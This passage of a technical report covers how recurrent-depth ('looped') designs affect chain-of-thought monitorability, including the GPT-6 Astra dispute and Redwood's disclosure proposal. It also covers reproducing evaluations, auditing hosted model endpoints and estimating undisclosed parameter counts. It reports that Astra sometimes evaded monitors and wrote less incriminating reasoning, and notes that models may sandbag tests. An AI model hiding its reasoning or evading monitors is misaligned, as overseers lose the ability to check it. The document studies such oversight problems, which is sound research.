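For Gemma 3 1B this gives a depth of 1,976, close to the detailed figure. It also gives very different depths for the two "7-billion-parameter models" in the first section. At 4,096 tokens, the depth is about 2,460 for the model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and about 650 for the model with 8 layers of twice the width. If the developer ran the 32 layers twice, the depth would be about 4,900.

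Depth has grown slowly in ordinary models. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They estimate that depth has risen with roughly the fourth root of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters would be only about twice as deep. If past trends in training compute continue, they expect depth to double every three to four years. A developer that looped all of a model's layers twice would double its depth immediately.

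### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model used recurrent depth, also called looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, described the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the change "potentially reckless". He noted that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

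Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

A looped transformer runs its loops before each token, so it can still write out its chain of thought token by token. Kahn's article overstates the limit on readability when it describes the final answer as the model's only readable output.

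Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied publicly that the depth of the computation in its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers also said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. This nearly confirms the report, though Pachocki did not mention loops in his own statement about depth.

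The statement was hard to check. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders don't know what figure to double. Pachocki also didn't explain how OpenAI had measured depth, or whether the limit applied to one token or to a whole answer. Depth could be much greater over a whole answer, because in some looped designs the early loops for one token can read internal results that later loops produced for previous tokens. Sheffield and colleagues point out that depth then grows with the number of tokens, even if each token gets only a few loops.

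The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on another problem. He pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" for the number of loops, if OpenAI had set the dial low and could easily turn it up.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a *Safety overview* (2026) that listed reduced monitorability among its main findings. Astra had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade monitors when OpenAI's testers pushed it to. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, and did not name architecture as a cause of the decline in monitorability.

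Outsiders tried to test the depth claim by giving Astra long chains of arithmetic to do without written reasoning. On versions designed to defeat statistical shortcuts, it handled chains roughly three times as long as the other OpenAI models could. This suggests greater depth but doesn't refute Pachocki. Nobody has shown that the length of chain a model can handle rises in proportion to its depth, and better training could teach a model to use its layers more fully. Pachocki was also comparing Astra with GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Astra could therefore be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit his description.

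| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's published finding |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, with no independent check |
| Astra loops some of its layers | Press report, which Sheffield and colleagues still treated as unconfirmed in November |
| Astra runs three or four loops | A guess in the forum post, based on the chief scientist's statement |
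| Looping made Astra less monitorable | Outside inference; Sheffield and colleagues find it plausible but call the cause unclear |

### Whether looping differs from adding layers

Some people think monitoring a 32-layer model that runs its layers twice is no harder than monitoring a 64-layer model that runs them once, because both can take the same number of steps between tokens. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* agrees when the depths are equal, and suggests the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, since reusing the same parameters restricts what it can compute. If this is right, evaluators should ask OpenAI for a depth figure and care much less about whether that depth comes from looping.

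The author is still more worried about looped models overall, because their depth is easier to increase. Making an ordinary transformer deeper requires training a deeper model, which is slow and expensive. In a looped transformer, the number of loops can be a setting that the developer changes after training. Huginn, an experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with 32 loops on average and then shown to make good use of 64.

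It is unknown whether this would work in a leading model. In a survey of the research done by an AI model, larger models used fewer loops. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops, while Loopie, with 20 billion total parameters and 2 billion active, used two. Extra loops may be a poor use of computation beyond a certain point. But even Loopie is far smaller than the leading models, so this evidence is only slightly reassuring.

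The researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that a moderate limit on depth provides much safety. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low, and he considers one in the hundreds a "fake bound". The post's author thinks he means layers, since ordinary models already have hundreds or thousands of serial operations between tokens. If Irving is right, knowing that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 matters less than either side of the dispute assumed.

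### GLM-5.4, a looped model by announcement

Outsiders had to piece together Astra's design, but the Chinese company Z.ai promoted GLM-5.4's looped design when it launched the model in November 2026. According to the technology news site kv.by, the model runs a block of 28 layers twice, and the second pass refines the results of the first. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on GLM-5, an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claims that the new model performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. kv.by found no independent tests to support that comparison.

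Outsiders can already estimate the change in depth from the number of layers in the block and the number of passes. The cloud company Vultr lists 78 layers for the earlier GLM-5.3. If Z.ai kept that number for GLM-5.4, the second pass brings the total to 106 layer runs and increases the depth by about 36 per cent. This rough estimate assumes that the two passes keep separate internal records of earlier tokens, but it is still more informative than a multiple of GPT-4's unknown depth.

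How Z.ai made the model is also relevant to Greenblatt's worry. The company reportedly found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones for the same computation, so it adapted a finished model instead. In a trial with a 30-billion-parameter version, this improved the model markedly for about 10 per cent more training compute. If that holds for larger models, a developer can add a loop to a model it already has with modest extra training compute. The design doesn't seem to have made GLM-5.4 write less, since kv.by reports that the model tends to reason and check itself for too long.

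### Redwood's disclosure proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), a three-part recommendation on what AI companies should report.

Redwood proposes that companies regularly publish depth figures for all their "near-frontier" models, with outside verification. It defines these as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Each report would give the greatest depth among models in significant use, typical figures for widely used ones, and the method of calculation. Redwood suggests stating each figure as a multiple of the depth of an open-weight model, calculated in the same way, so that anyone could reproduce the baseline. If the baseline were GPT-4, nobody outside OpenAI could do so.

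Companies would also share their evidence about monitorability with outside experts for review. The experts would see unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, with redactions to protect intellectual property. Redwood suggests a review about every six months, and possibly another whenever a new design makes a leading model much deeper.

Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it thinks could endanger monitorability, what evidence would persuade it that one was safe, and how it would trade performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much it is investing in these architectures.

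Redwood Research does not think verifiers need to see the architecture. Interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements to the verifier could be enough. Companies would agree to this more easily, but verifiers would have to rely on what employees tell them. Google DeepMind's program calculates a bound on depth within seconds, so a stronger check would be for the verifier to watch someone run it on the real model code. This would reveal little about the model's size, because width has only a small effect on depth, but it would probably reveal the approximate number of layers.

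The proposal would have answered some of the questions about Astra, though perhaps not Greenblatt's. A company that kept its loop count low could truthfully report a low depth. In their November paper, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that also reporting the greatest depth at which the model would readily run and perform well could be informative. Evaluators need that figure to know how far someone could raise the loop count.

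### What depth misses

Some models' measured depth overstates the depth that matters for safety. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high measured depth because every layer runs two long normalisation procedures, each of which adds about 100 to the count. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so the model can't be doing hidden reasoning there. Sheffield and colleagues accept that this is a flaw in their measure and suggest that a company could justify leaving out such steps by disclosing how much arithmetic and how many parameters they involve. Kimi K3 is a harder case. It uses a form of attention that increases its depth, and they consider this added depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers.

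Monitoring can also become much harder while depth stays low. If agents that already reason at length in internal states started exchanging those states instead of text, depth might change little, but many more computations would be connected with no text between them to read. Redwood therefore wants companies to say whether their agents share internal memory. Sheffield and colleagues also propose separately measuring the total arithmetic done by any group of models that communicate without readable text.

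The measure also leaves out training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning could have made Astra's chain of thought less informative without changing the model's depth, and Pachocki's remark about reasons unrelated to architecture fits that explanation. Even an accurately calculated depth gives only an upper limit on how much unseen reasoning a model could do, and the model may do far less.

### Whether direct tests could replace depth

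Since depth is only a proxy, evaluators could skip it and measure monitorability itself, or measure what a model can do when it isn't allowed to write down its reasoning. Redwood suggests the second kind of test as an addition or alternative to depth reports. If a new design improved a model's performance without written reasoning much more than its overall performance, that would be a warning sign. DiffusionGemma is a good argument for direct tests, because Engels and colleagues measured no loss of monitorability even though its depth of 608,016 would have suggested a large one.

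Sheffield and colleagues support such tests but argue that they can't replace depth. The result depends on the tasks and on how hard the evaluator tries to elicit the behaviour. A model that can solve a problem without writing may not try to, or may underperform on purpose. Training it further to rule this out may teach it abilities it didn't have. A test of its current behaviour also doesn't show what it could do with more loops. These objections seem right, but they are reasons not to rely on tests alone, and they don't make depth a better measure of monitorability where the two disagree.

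Evaluators of Astra need both test results and architectural information. OpenAI's tests showed that monitorability had fallen, but outsiders couldn't tell whether architecture was responsible without a depth figure to compare with those of OpenAI's earlier models. If depth had increased only slightly, they would have reason to look at training instead.

The depth reports are also worth keeping because evaluators can calculate depth while the design is still a proposal. They can test monitorability only once a model exists, by which time the developer may have spent a great deal on training it.

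## Reproducing results and confirming which model was tested

When an evaluator reports a jailbreak rate or a fall in monitorability for a particular model, others can check the result only if they can repeat the work. They might rerun the evaluation on the same model, look for the same effect in a comparable model, or retrain the model from scratch. Knowing the model's parameter count and architecture helps with each of these in a different way.

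| Aim | What size contributes | What architecture contributes | What else evaluators need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun an evaluation on the same model | The memory needed to load the weights | How memory use grows with the length of the text | The weights or a stable hosted copy, a fixed version, the numerical precision, prompts, test harness, settings and random seeds |
| Repeat a finding on a comparable model | Which models are of similar scale | Which models share the relevant design | Prompts and test harness, and some knowledge of how each developer trained its model |
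| Retrain the model | Part of the training compute estimate | The full design, in enough detail to build it | Training data and its order, code, training settings, random seeds and a great deal of computing |

### Rerunning an evaluation on the same model

A model's name and size don't identify its weights, as the two versions of Mistral Large 4 showed. Researchers who use open-weight models can identify the weights they tested by recording a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files change. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of training models to reply in the user's variety of a language, gives a hash for every checkpoint (saved set of weights) it used.

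Outsiders can't reproduce results for a closed model or confirm which model was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 with live models such as o3, and notes that the scores for those live models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores OpenAI published at launch.

The evaluator also needs the prompts, the settings and the test harness (the program that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers). Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, released a tool alongside Kimi K2.6 for checking whether other companies run its open models correctly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives reference scores and the settings used to get them. For example, the score of 98.4 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems is an average over 32 attempts, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer and a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly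 the model picks each token).

A random seed fixes the random choices in a run, but it doesn't guarantee identical text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) removed the randomness by making Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B always pick the most likely token. Over 100 prompts, the outputs from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines. They attributed the mismatches to small variations in chip arithmetic and differences between the hosts' software.

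Evaluators should therefore expect a similar average score, and they need several runs to know how much scores vary by chance. In the same study, Gemma-2-9B averaged 28.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points across four runs, so a score of 33 per cent from a second team would have been consistent with that result.

### Hardware for a trillion-parameter model

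Suppose an evaluator wants to rerun a test on Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion total parameters, using their own servers. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.05 terabytes. The evaluator needs at least eight accelerators (AI chips) with 141 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H200, because seven hold only 987 gigabytes.

| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Minimum number of 141 GB accelerators | Memory left over |
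|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 TB | 15 | 15 GB |
| 1 | 1.05 TB | 8 | 78 GB |
| 0.5 | 525 GB | 4 | 39 GB |

The 49 billion active parameters don't reduce these numbers. The router can pick any of the experts for the next token, so all of them normally have to be in memory.

Architecture determines how much text a model can process in the leftover memory. While processing a text, the model stores key and value numbers for every token in every layer. For the 6.74-billion-parameter decoder in the first section, with two bytes per number, this takes 32 layers × 2 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte per token. A text of 32,768 tokens would need 17 gigabytes. A much larger model would probably need more, unless its attention blocks store these numbers compactly, and a parameter count doesn't show whether they do.

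Running the model at one byte per parameter may also change what the evaluator is testing. If the developer released the weights at two bytes, the version that fits on eight accelerators is a quantized copy, and its scores may differ from the original's. Developers release models at different precisions. Moonshot released Kimi K3 at four bits (half a byte) per parameter, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, still too much for eight accelerators. QuantTrio's community version, *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, uses two and a half bits per parameter and runs on eight H200s. Its model card reports a quantization loss about ten times as high at two bits as at four. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines quantized files in public registries that don't work at all.

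### Repeating a finding on a comparable model

Few academic groups have eight H200s to spare, so many will look for the same effect in a smaller or more accessible model. Size and architecture can be poor guides for choosing one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measured how much the text written by 13 models differed. Models from the same family wrote more similar text than models of similar size from different families, which suggests that training data matters more than scale. However, some generations of OpenAI's GPT models wrote very different text, so a shared family name does not guarantee similarity.

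Choosing a comparison model by parameter count alone can mislead. The two studies of evaluation awareness and model size conflict, and an evaluator who chose this way could have agreed with either one, depending on the model family.

Which properties an evaluator should match when comparing models depends on the question. To test how much a model can work out without writing anything down, an evaluator should match depth and looping before size. For a test of memorisation, total parameters and the amount of training data matter more. For most behaviour that comes from post-training, such as refusals, knowing a model's size and architecture helps little, and the evaluator needs to know how each developer trained its model.

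### Retraining and fully open models

Retraining a model requires a complete description of its architecture, which is the easiest requirement to meet, as well as the training data, the proportions and order in which the developer used it, the training code and the settings. A few projects publish nearly all of this. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, lists checkpoints from every major training stage, training configurations, data mixtures, training code and evaluation protocols.

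OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best-known family of fully open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its third generation. Researchers can download OLMo 3 7B as it was after pretraining, after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and in its final form. If the final model behaves badly, they can test each version to find when the behaviour appeared. *Answering in the User's Variety* used similar sequences of versions for six OLMo models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

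*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used checkpoints saved during pretraining to examine why a language model's internal numbers come to predict activity in one half of the human brain better than in the other. Its main experiments covered ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens, each trained on roughly two and a half times as many tokens as the one before. The researchers concluded that the asymmetry emerges with the model's formal linguistic competence, meaning its command of grammar and well-formed language. They also tested two Pythia models, with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to check that the result wasn't specific to OLMo.

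All ten OLMo checkpoints have 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and the same number of parameters, so nobody could tell them apart by size or architecture. If the Allen Institute had released only the finished weights, the researchers would have had nothing to compare. As far as they knew, OLMo 2 7B was the best open-weight model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints for this purpose.

An outside group could also afford to retrain a model of this size. By the 6ND estimate, the main pretraining stage of a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. At the speed and utilisation that the European Commission assumes for an H100, that is about 94,000 chip-hours, or 39 days on 100 chips. The example estimate for Mistral Large 4, which assumed 30 trillion tokens, was about 5 million chip-hours, or nearly seven months on 1,000 chips. Almost no third-party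 evaluator could retrain the largest models, however much the developer discloses.

Retraining doesn't recreate the original weights exactly, because small differences in arithmetic between chips and software versions add up over a long training run. The result is a closely related model, which is useful for checking whether a training method has the effect a developer claims. Even fully open projects leave gaps in their documentation, as Islam and Zaman found for OLMo 3.

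### One name, several models

Most people test a leading model through its developer's service, and the service's name may cover more than one model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. It chose based on the conversation's type, complexity and need for tools, and on whether the user had asked for careful thought. Once users reached their usage limit, smaller "mini" versions of both models answered instead.

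A person testing "GPT-5" in ChatGPT could have received answers from four models, and no single parameter count or claim about opaque serial depth would have described them all. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models, so a prompt that went to the reasoning model one week might have gone to the fast one the next.

Software developers could query the reasoning model directly, along with its mini version and a still smaller "nano" version, so an evaluator could have used that route to be sure which model had answered. But the results would have described the reasoning model, and most questions in ChatGPT went to the fast one. The system card reports results separately for each component. An evaluator can at least do the same, and ask the developer for each component's size, architecture and share of messages.

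### Testing 31 hosted copies of Llama

Many companies host copies of open-weight models and may not run them as the developer released them. A host can cut its costs by quantizing the model or substituting a smaller one. It might also add a hidden watermark to the model's output or make a mistake with the settings.

Gao and colleagues developed a test for this. They collect answers to the same prompts from the hosted copy and from the developer's weights, which they run themselves. They then compare pairs of answers and count the positions at which the text matches. The distance between the two sources is:

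distance = average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the host's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

If answers matched at 12 positions on average within the reference set, 14 within the host's set and 10 between the two sets, the distance would be 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. Repeating the calculation many times with both sets drawn from the reference weights shows how large a distance can arise by chance.

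The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, its median detection rate for changes such as quantization and watermarking was 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at distinguishing two-byte from four-byte precision.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests, run in summer 2024, of 31 endpoints (hosted copies that other software can query) from nine companies. The endpoints offered four Llama models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. Each test compared 250 short passages continuing extracts from Wikipedia with output from Meta's weights. For the 8-billion-parameter models, 200 answers to coding problems and 200 to general instructions were also compared. Each test was repeated on ten samples, and an endpoint failed if at least half of these differed significantly from the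 output of Meta's weights at both two-byte and four-byte precision. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed at least one test.

Some differences were large. Perplexity's copy of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers in the published examples were less varied than the reference answers, possibly because of a sampling setting. The test can't show why an endpoint differs. Of the nine companies, only Fireworks AI and Together AI disclosed optimisations that could change a model's output. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the team shared no results with any of the companies before publication.

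Each audit cost less than a dollar, so evaluators have no financial reason to skip it. But the test requires the reference weights or a trusted copy, so an outsider can't use it to check whether a developer serves the closed model it claims to. The test can still show whether a closed model's behaviour has changed between two dates.

### Detecting quantized copies

A quantized copy is a cheap substitute that is hard to detect. Cai and colleagues compared several ways of detecting one.

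| Method | Result on quantized copies |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing | 49–52 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 |
| Ask the model about its size or precision | Reliable answers less than 5 per cent of the time |
| Gao and colleagues' test | Detected fewer than 20 per cent of cases for smaller models |
| Compare benchmark scores | Little difference (for Llama-3 70B on the MMLU knowledge test, 78.2 per cent for the original and 77.8 for the copy) |
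| Compare the probabilities assigned to each token | The strongest signal, but it needs reference weights and a host that reveals the probabilities |

In earlier work, similar classifiers told unrelated models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, and larger and smaller models from one family with about 80 per cent. A quantized copy's writing style is apparently too close to the original's for such classifiers to distinguish them.

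The result for Gao and colleagues' test is much worse than the 77.4 per cent in the original paper. That figure is a median over several kinds of change, averaged over five models, so it can hide poor results for small models, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The test also did poorly when a host mixed models, and it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a quantized copy of a larger Llama model.

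A dishonest host could also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) says a good audit must resist this tactic, be accurate and use few queries. It proposes a statistical test for checking hosts of open-weight models.

### Substitution audits in 2026

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official services aren't available. They found these services in the code of 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints failed a check that tries to identify a model from its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of questions on a medical test correctly through Google's own service, but only about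 37 per cent through the resellers. Harmfulness scores were sometimes well below the official model's and sometimes nearly double. A safety researcher who had used one of these services could have published a result about a different model from the one named in the paper.

Other methods identify a model by behaviour that is hard to disguise. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask an endpoint for random digits or strings, because each model's answers are biased in their own way. Their method can also estimate what share of requests a host diverts to another model. In simulated audits of 80 queries, it detected a 30 per cent diversion 85 per cent of the time. That rate covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to be suitable, and many of the rest were close relatives. The researchers could also distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving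 the same open-weight model, which they attribute to quantization and differences in low-level software.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and compared them with the usual answers of 94 models. Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5 per cent of the time. Parikh then tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, and 92 matched the advertised model.

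One of the other four claimed to serve Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Google's Gemma 4 31B. When Parikh asked, it usually identified itself as Gemma 4. It also charged for exactly as many input tokens as other hosts' copies of Gemma 4 did. Models split text into tokens differently, so the matching counts are fairly strong independent evidence. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter. A second mismatch was consistent with the claimed model running with its reasoning turned off. The other two, one of them Mistral's own service, remain unresolved.

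An endpoint that matches its claimed model in this test may still serve a quantized copy of it. Of the 92 endpoints that matched, 18 differed measurably from other hosts' copies of the same model. The method also assigns every endpoint to one of the 94 models it covers, so it would misidentify any other model.

Hidden instructions complicate all of these tests because they can change a model's answers even when the weights are exactly as claimed. Parikh found that Grok 4.7 charged for 1,247 input tokens when asked for the date, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, so the service was presumably adding a long text to each message. According to Parikh, *AgentProv* (2026) found that hidden instructions caused Gao and colleagues' test to reject honest hosts 67 per cent of the time, and the rank-based test 53 per cent of the time. *AgentProv* proposes judging a host by which tools the model chooses instead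 of how it words its answers.

### What a published architecture adds

If a developer publishes a model's width and vocabulary size, an evaluator may be able to check them against an endpoint. The example decoder calculates its 32,000 scores for the next token from a list of 4,096 numbers, so its scores can vary in only 4,096 independent directions. An evaluator can collect more than 4,096 sets of scores, measure how much they vary in each direction, and look for a sharp drop after the 4,096th direction. If the drop came after the 8,192nd, the endpoint would be serving some other model, such as the version with 8 layers of twice the width.

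Cai and colleagues report that this method recovers the width accurately, but consider it impractical because no well-known host reveals the full set of scores. A match would also prove little, since OLMo 2 7B has the same width and number of layers as the example decoder and the measurement would not distinguish them. For open-weight models, the published tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is currently more useful, as the Gemma 4 case shows.

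Quantization and further training don't change a model's parameter count or architecture, so an evaluator can't detect either one by checking the published figures. An evaluator who confirmed every published dimension of Large 4 still wouldn't know which of its two versions the endpoint was serving.

An evaluator needs the host's cooperation to prove which weights produced an answer. Each calculation can be proved mathematically, but this can be slow. Gao and colleagues cite a proof that took 41 minutes for one prediction by a small image model. Cai and colleagues favour trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip whose contents the host can't alter unnoticed. The chip produces a signed report on the software inside, and that software checks the hash of the weights before it runs the model. In their test with Llama-3-8B, this reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent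 with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15 per cent with one.

The inference software has to be open for inspection, but the weights can stay private. For a closed model, the evaluator could confirm that the weights served under the model's name hadn't changed since the last test, without learning anything else about them. This would show that two teams had tested the same model. It wouldn't verify the developer's published parameter count, though the protected software could presumably count the parameters and include the total in its report. The evaluator would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and hosts would have to choose to offer the service.

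## Estimating an undisclosed parameter count from outside

When a developer doesn't publish a model's size, outsiders can try to estimate it from the model's cost and speed, from the probabilities that some services return with each answer, or from how much the model has memorised. Researchers test these methods on open-weight models, whose sizes they know. They can't check the estimates for closed models, because the developers have published no counts. The newest methods come from 2026 preprints.

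### Price and speed

Epoch AI has used inference economics to estimate a model's size from the cost of running it. Chips must read every active parameter from memory to generate each token, so a model with more active parameters is slower or more expensive to run on the same hardware.

Suppose a service writes 100 tokens per second for one user, and an outsider believes its chips can together read 20 terabytes per second from memory. The chips can read at most 200 gigabytes per token, so at one byte per parameter, the model has at most 200 billion active parameters. If the provider stores each parameter in half a byte, the limit rises to 400 billion, and if it uses twice as many chips as the outsider assumed, the limit doubles again. Estimates based on price also depend on the provider's margin. A price of $10 per million tokens covers a cost of $5 if the margin is 50 per cent, but only $2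 if it is 80 per cent.

Li puts the uncertainty of estimates based on inference economics at a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know the hardware, the numerical precision or how many users' requests the provider processes together. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, considers such estimates unreliable for similar reasons. These estimates also mainly describe active parameters, so they can't be compared directly with an estimate of a model's total parameters.

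### Recovering a model's width in 2024

In 2024, research groups led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson separately found the widths of models behind commercial services, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Both groups used the limit on independent directions in a model's next-token scores, described in the previous section. The services returned only a few probabilities per answer, but they also let users raise or lower the score of a chosen token. The researchers could reconstruct the hidden scores from how the visible probabilities shifted.

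Most commercial providers have since removed that control and now return at most the probability of the token the model chose. Ellis and colleagues think this may have been a response to the 2024 results. The original method doesn't work under these restrictions.

Even when the method worked, it gave an evaluator little information about parameter count. The 6.74-billion-parameter decoder in the first section and its 556-billion-parameter version with 128 experts per layer both have a width of 4,096.

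### NightVision

In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues introduced NightVision, which estimates width, depth and parameter count despite the new restrictions. For width, it collects the probabilities of individual chosen tokens across a very large number of answers, then looks for the same limit on independent directions. For depth, it measures how long the model takes to process long prompts. Ellis and colleagues assume this time grows with the number of layers, the width and the square of the prompt's length, and calibrate the relationship on models whose design is known. A formula for a typical dense model then converts width and depth into a parameter count.

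They tested it on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The table gives the average errors.

| Test | Width | Depth | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 models | 23% | – | – |
| Models of at least 3 billion parameters, with the true width supplied | – | about 53% | about 53% |
| Larger models, with NightVision's own width estimate | about 40% | about 25% | about 65% |

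The depth error is lower in the last row even though the method had less information, possibly because the sets of models differ and errors in width and timing partly cancel out. NightVision found the exact width of 4 of the 32 models and came within 10 per cent for 12. Its width error for mixture-of-experts models averaged only 9 per cent. Its estimates of depth and parameter count were often off by more than 100 per cent for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, because reading the prompt no longer accounted for most of the response time.

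These errors would probably be larger for a leading closed model. The biggest model in the test had about a thirty-fifth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4, and wider models need more data. NightVision's estimate for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, was too low, apparently because even the maximum of about 800 billion tokens wasn't enough. A reasonable width estimate took a median of about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 for one model at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

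The timing calibration also has to suit the hardware and software that serve the model. The Qwen3.5 models followed a different line from the others, so an evaluator who didn't know a model's family could choose the wrong line. Ellis and colleagues haven't tested the timing method on mixture-of-experts models as companies deploy them. Their formula for dense models would give about 7 billion parameters for the 556-billion version of the example decoder. The formula also uses published details of a model's layers when available, but an outsider wouldn't have those details for a closed model.

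### Questions a model can answer only from memory

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes need only a model's written answers. A model can't work out when an obscure town was founded, so it must have stored the date to give it correctly. Choosing one year out of about 500 takes about 9 bits. Li cites estimates that language models can store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so each date needs at least 2.5 to 4.5 parameters. The number of such facts a model can recall therefore sets a minimum for its size.

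Nobody can count every fact a model knows, so Li asks a sample of 1,400 questions, divided into seven tiers of 200. Each question belongs to the tier of the first of six "landmark" models that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier contains questions that none of them can answer.

| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway |
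| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The year Hunan Normal University was founded |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | The year Lawrence Heritage State Park was founded |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | The year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded |
| 7 | None | The country where Tadekho Hill is |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, most of them easy. Li took 557 from the public database Wikidata, 345 from records of computer science researchers and 97 from a smaller set that was partly written by hand. Li dropped about 15 per cent of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark model answered them correctly and a larger one did not, which usually meant that the question was ambiguous. Li later excluded another 89 from scoring, mostly because several people or places shared a name.

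Another model grades the answers. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. On questions about researchers, a full point requires the person's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper, and the field alone earns half a point. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

### From a score to a parameter count

Li gave the questions to 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

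A = a log₁₀(N) + b

A is the score as a fraction, N is the number of parameters in billions, a is 0.159 and b is 0.242. The fit has an R² of 0.91, meaning that size, on a logarithmic scale, accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li reads the line in the other direction:

N = 10^((A − b) ÷ a)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67, and 10 to that power is about 4,700, so the estimate is about 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

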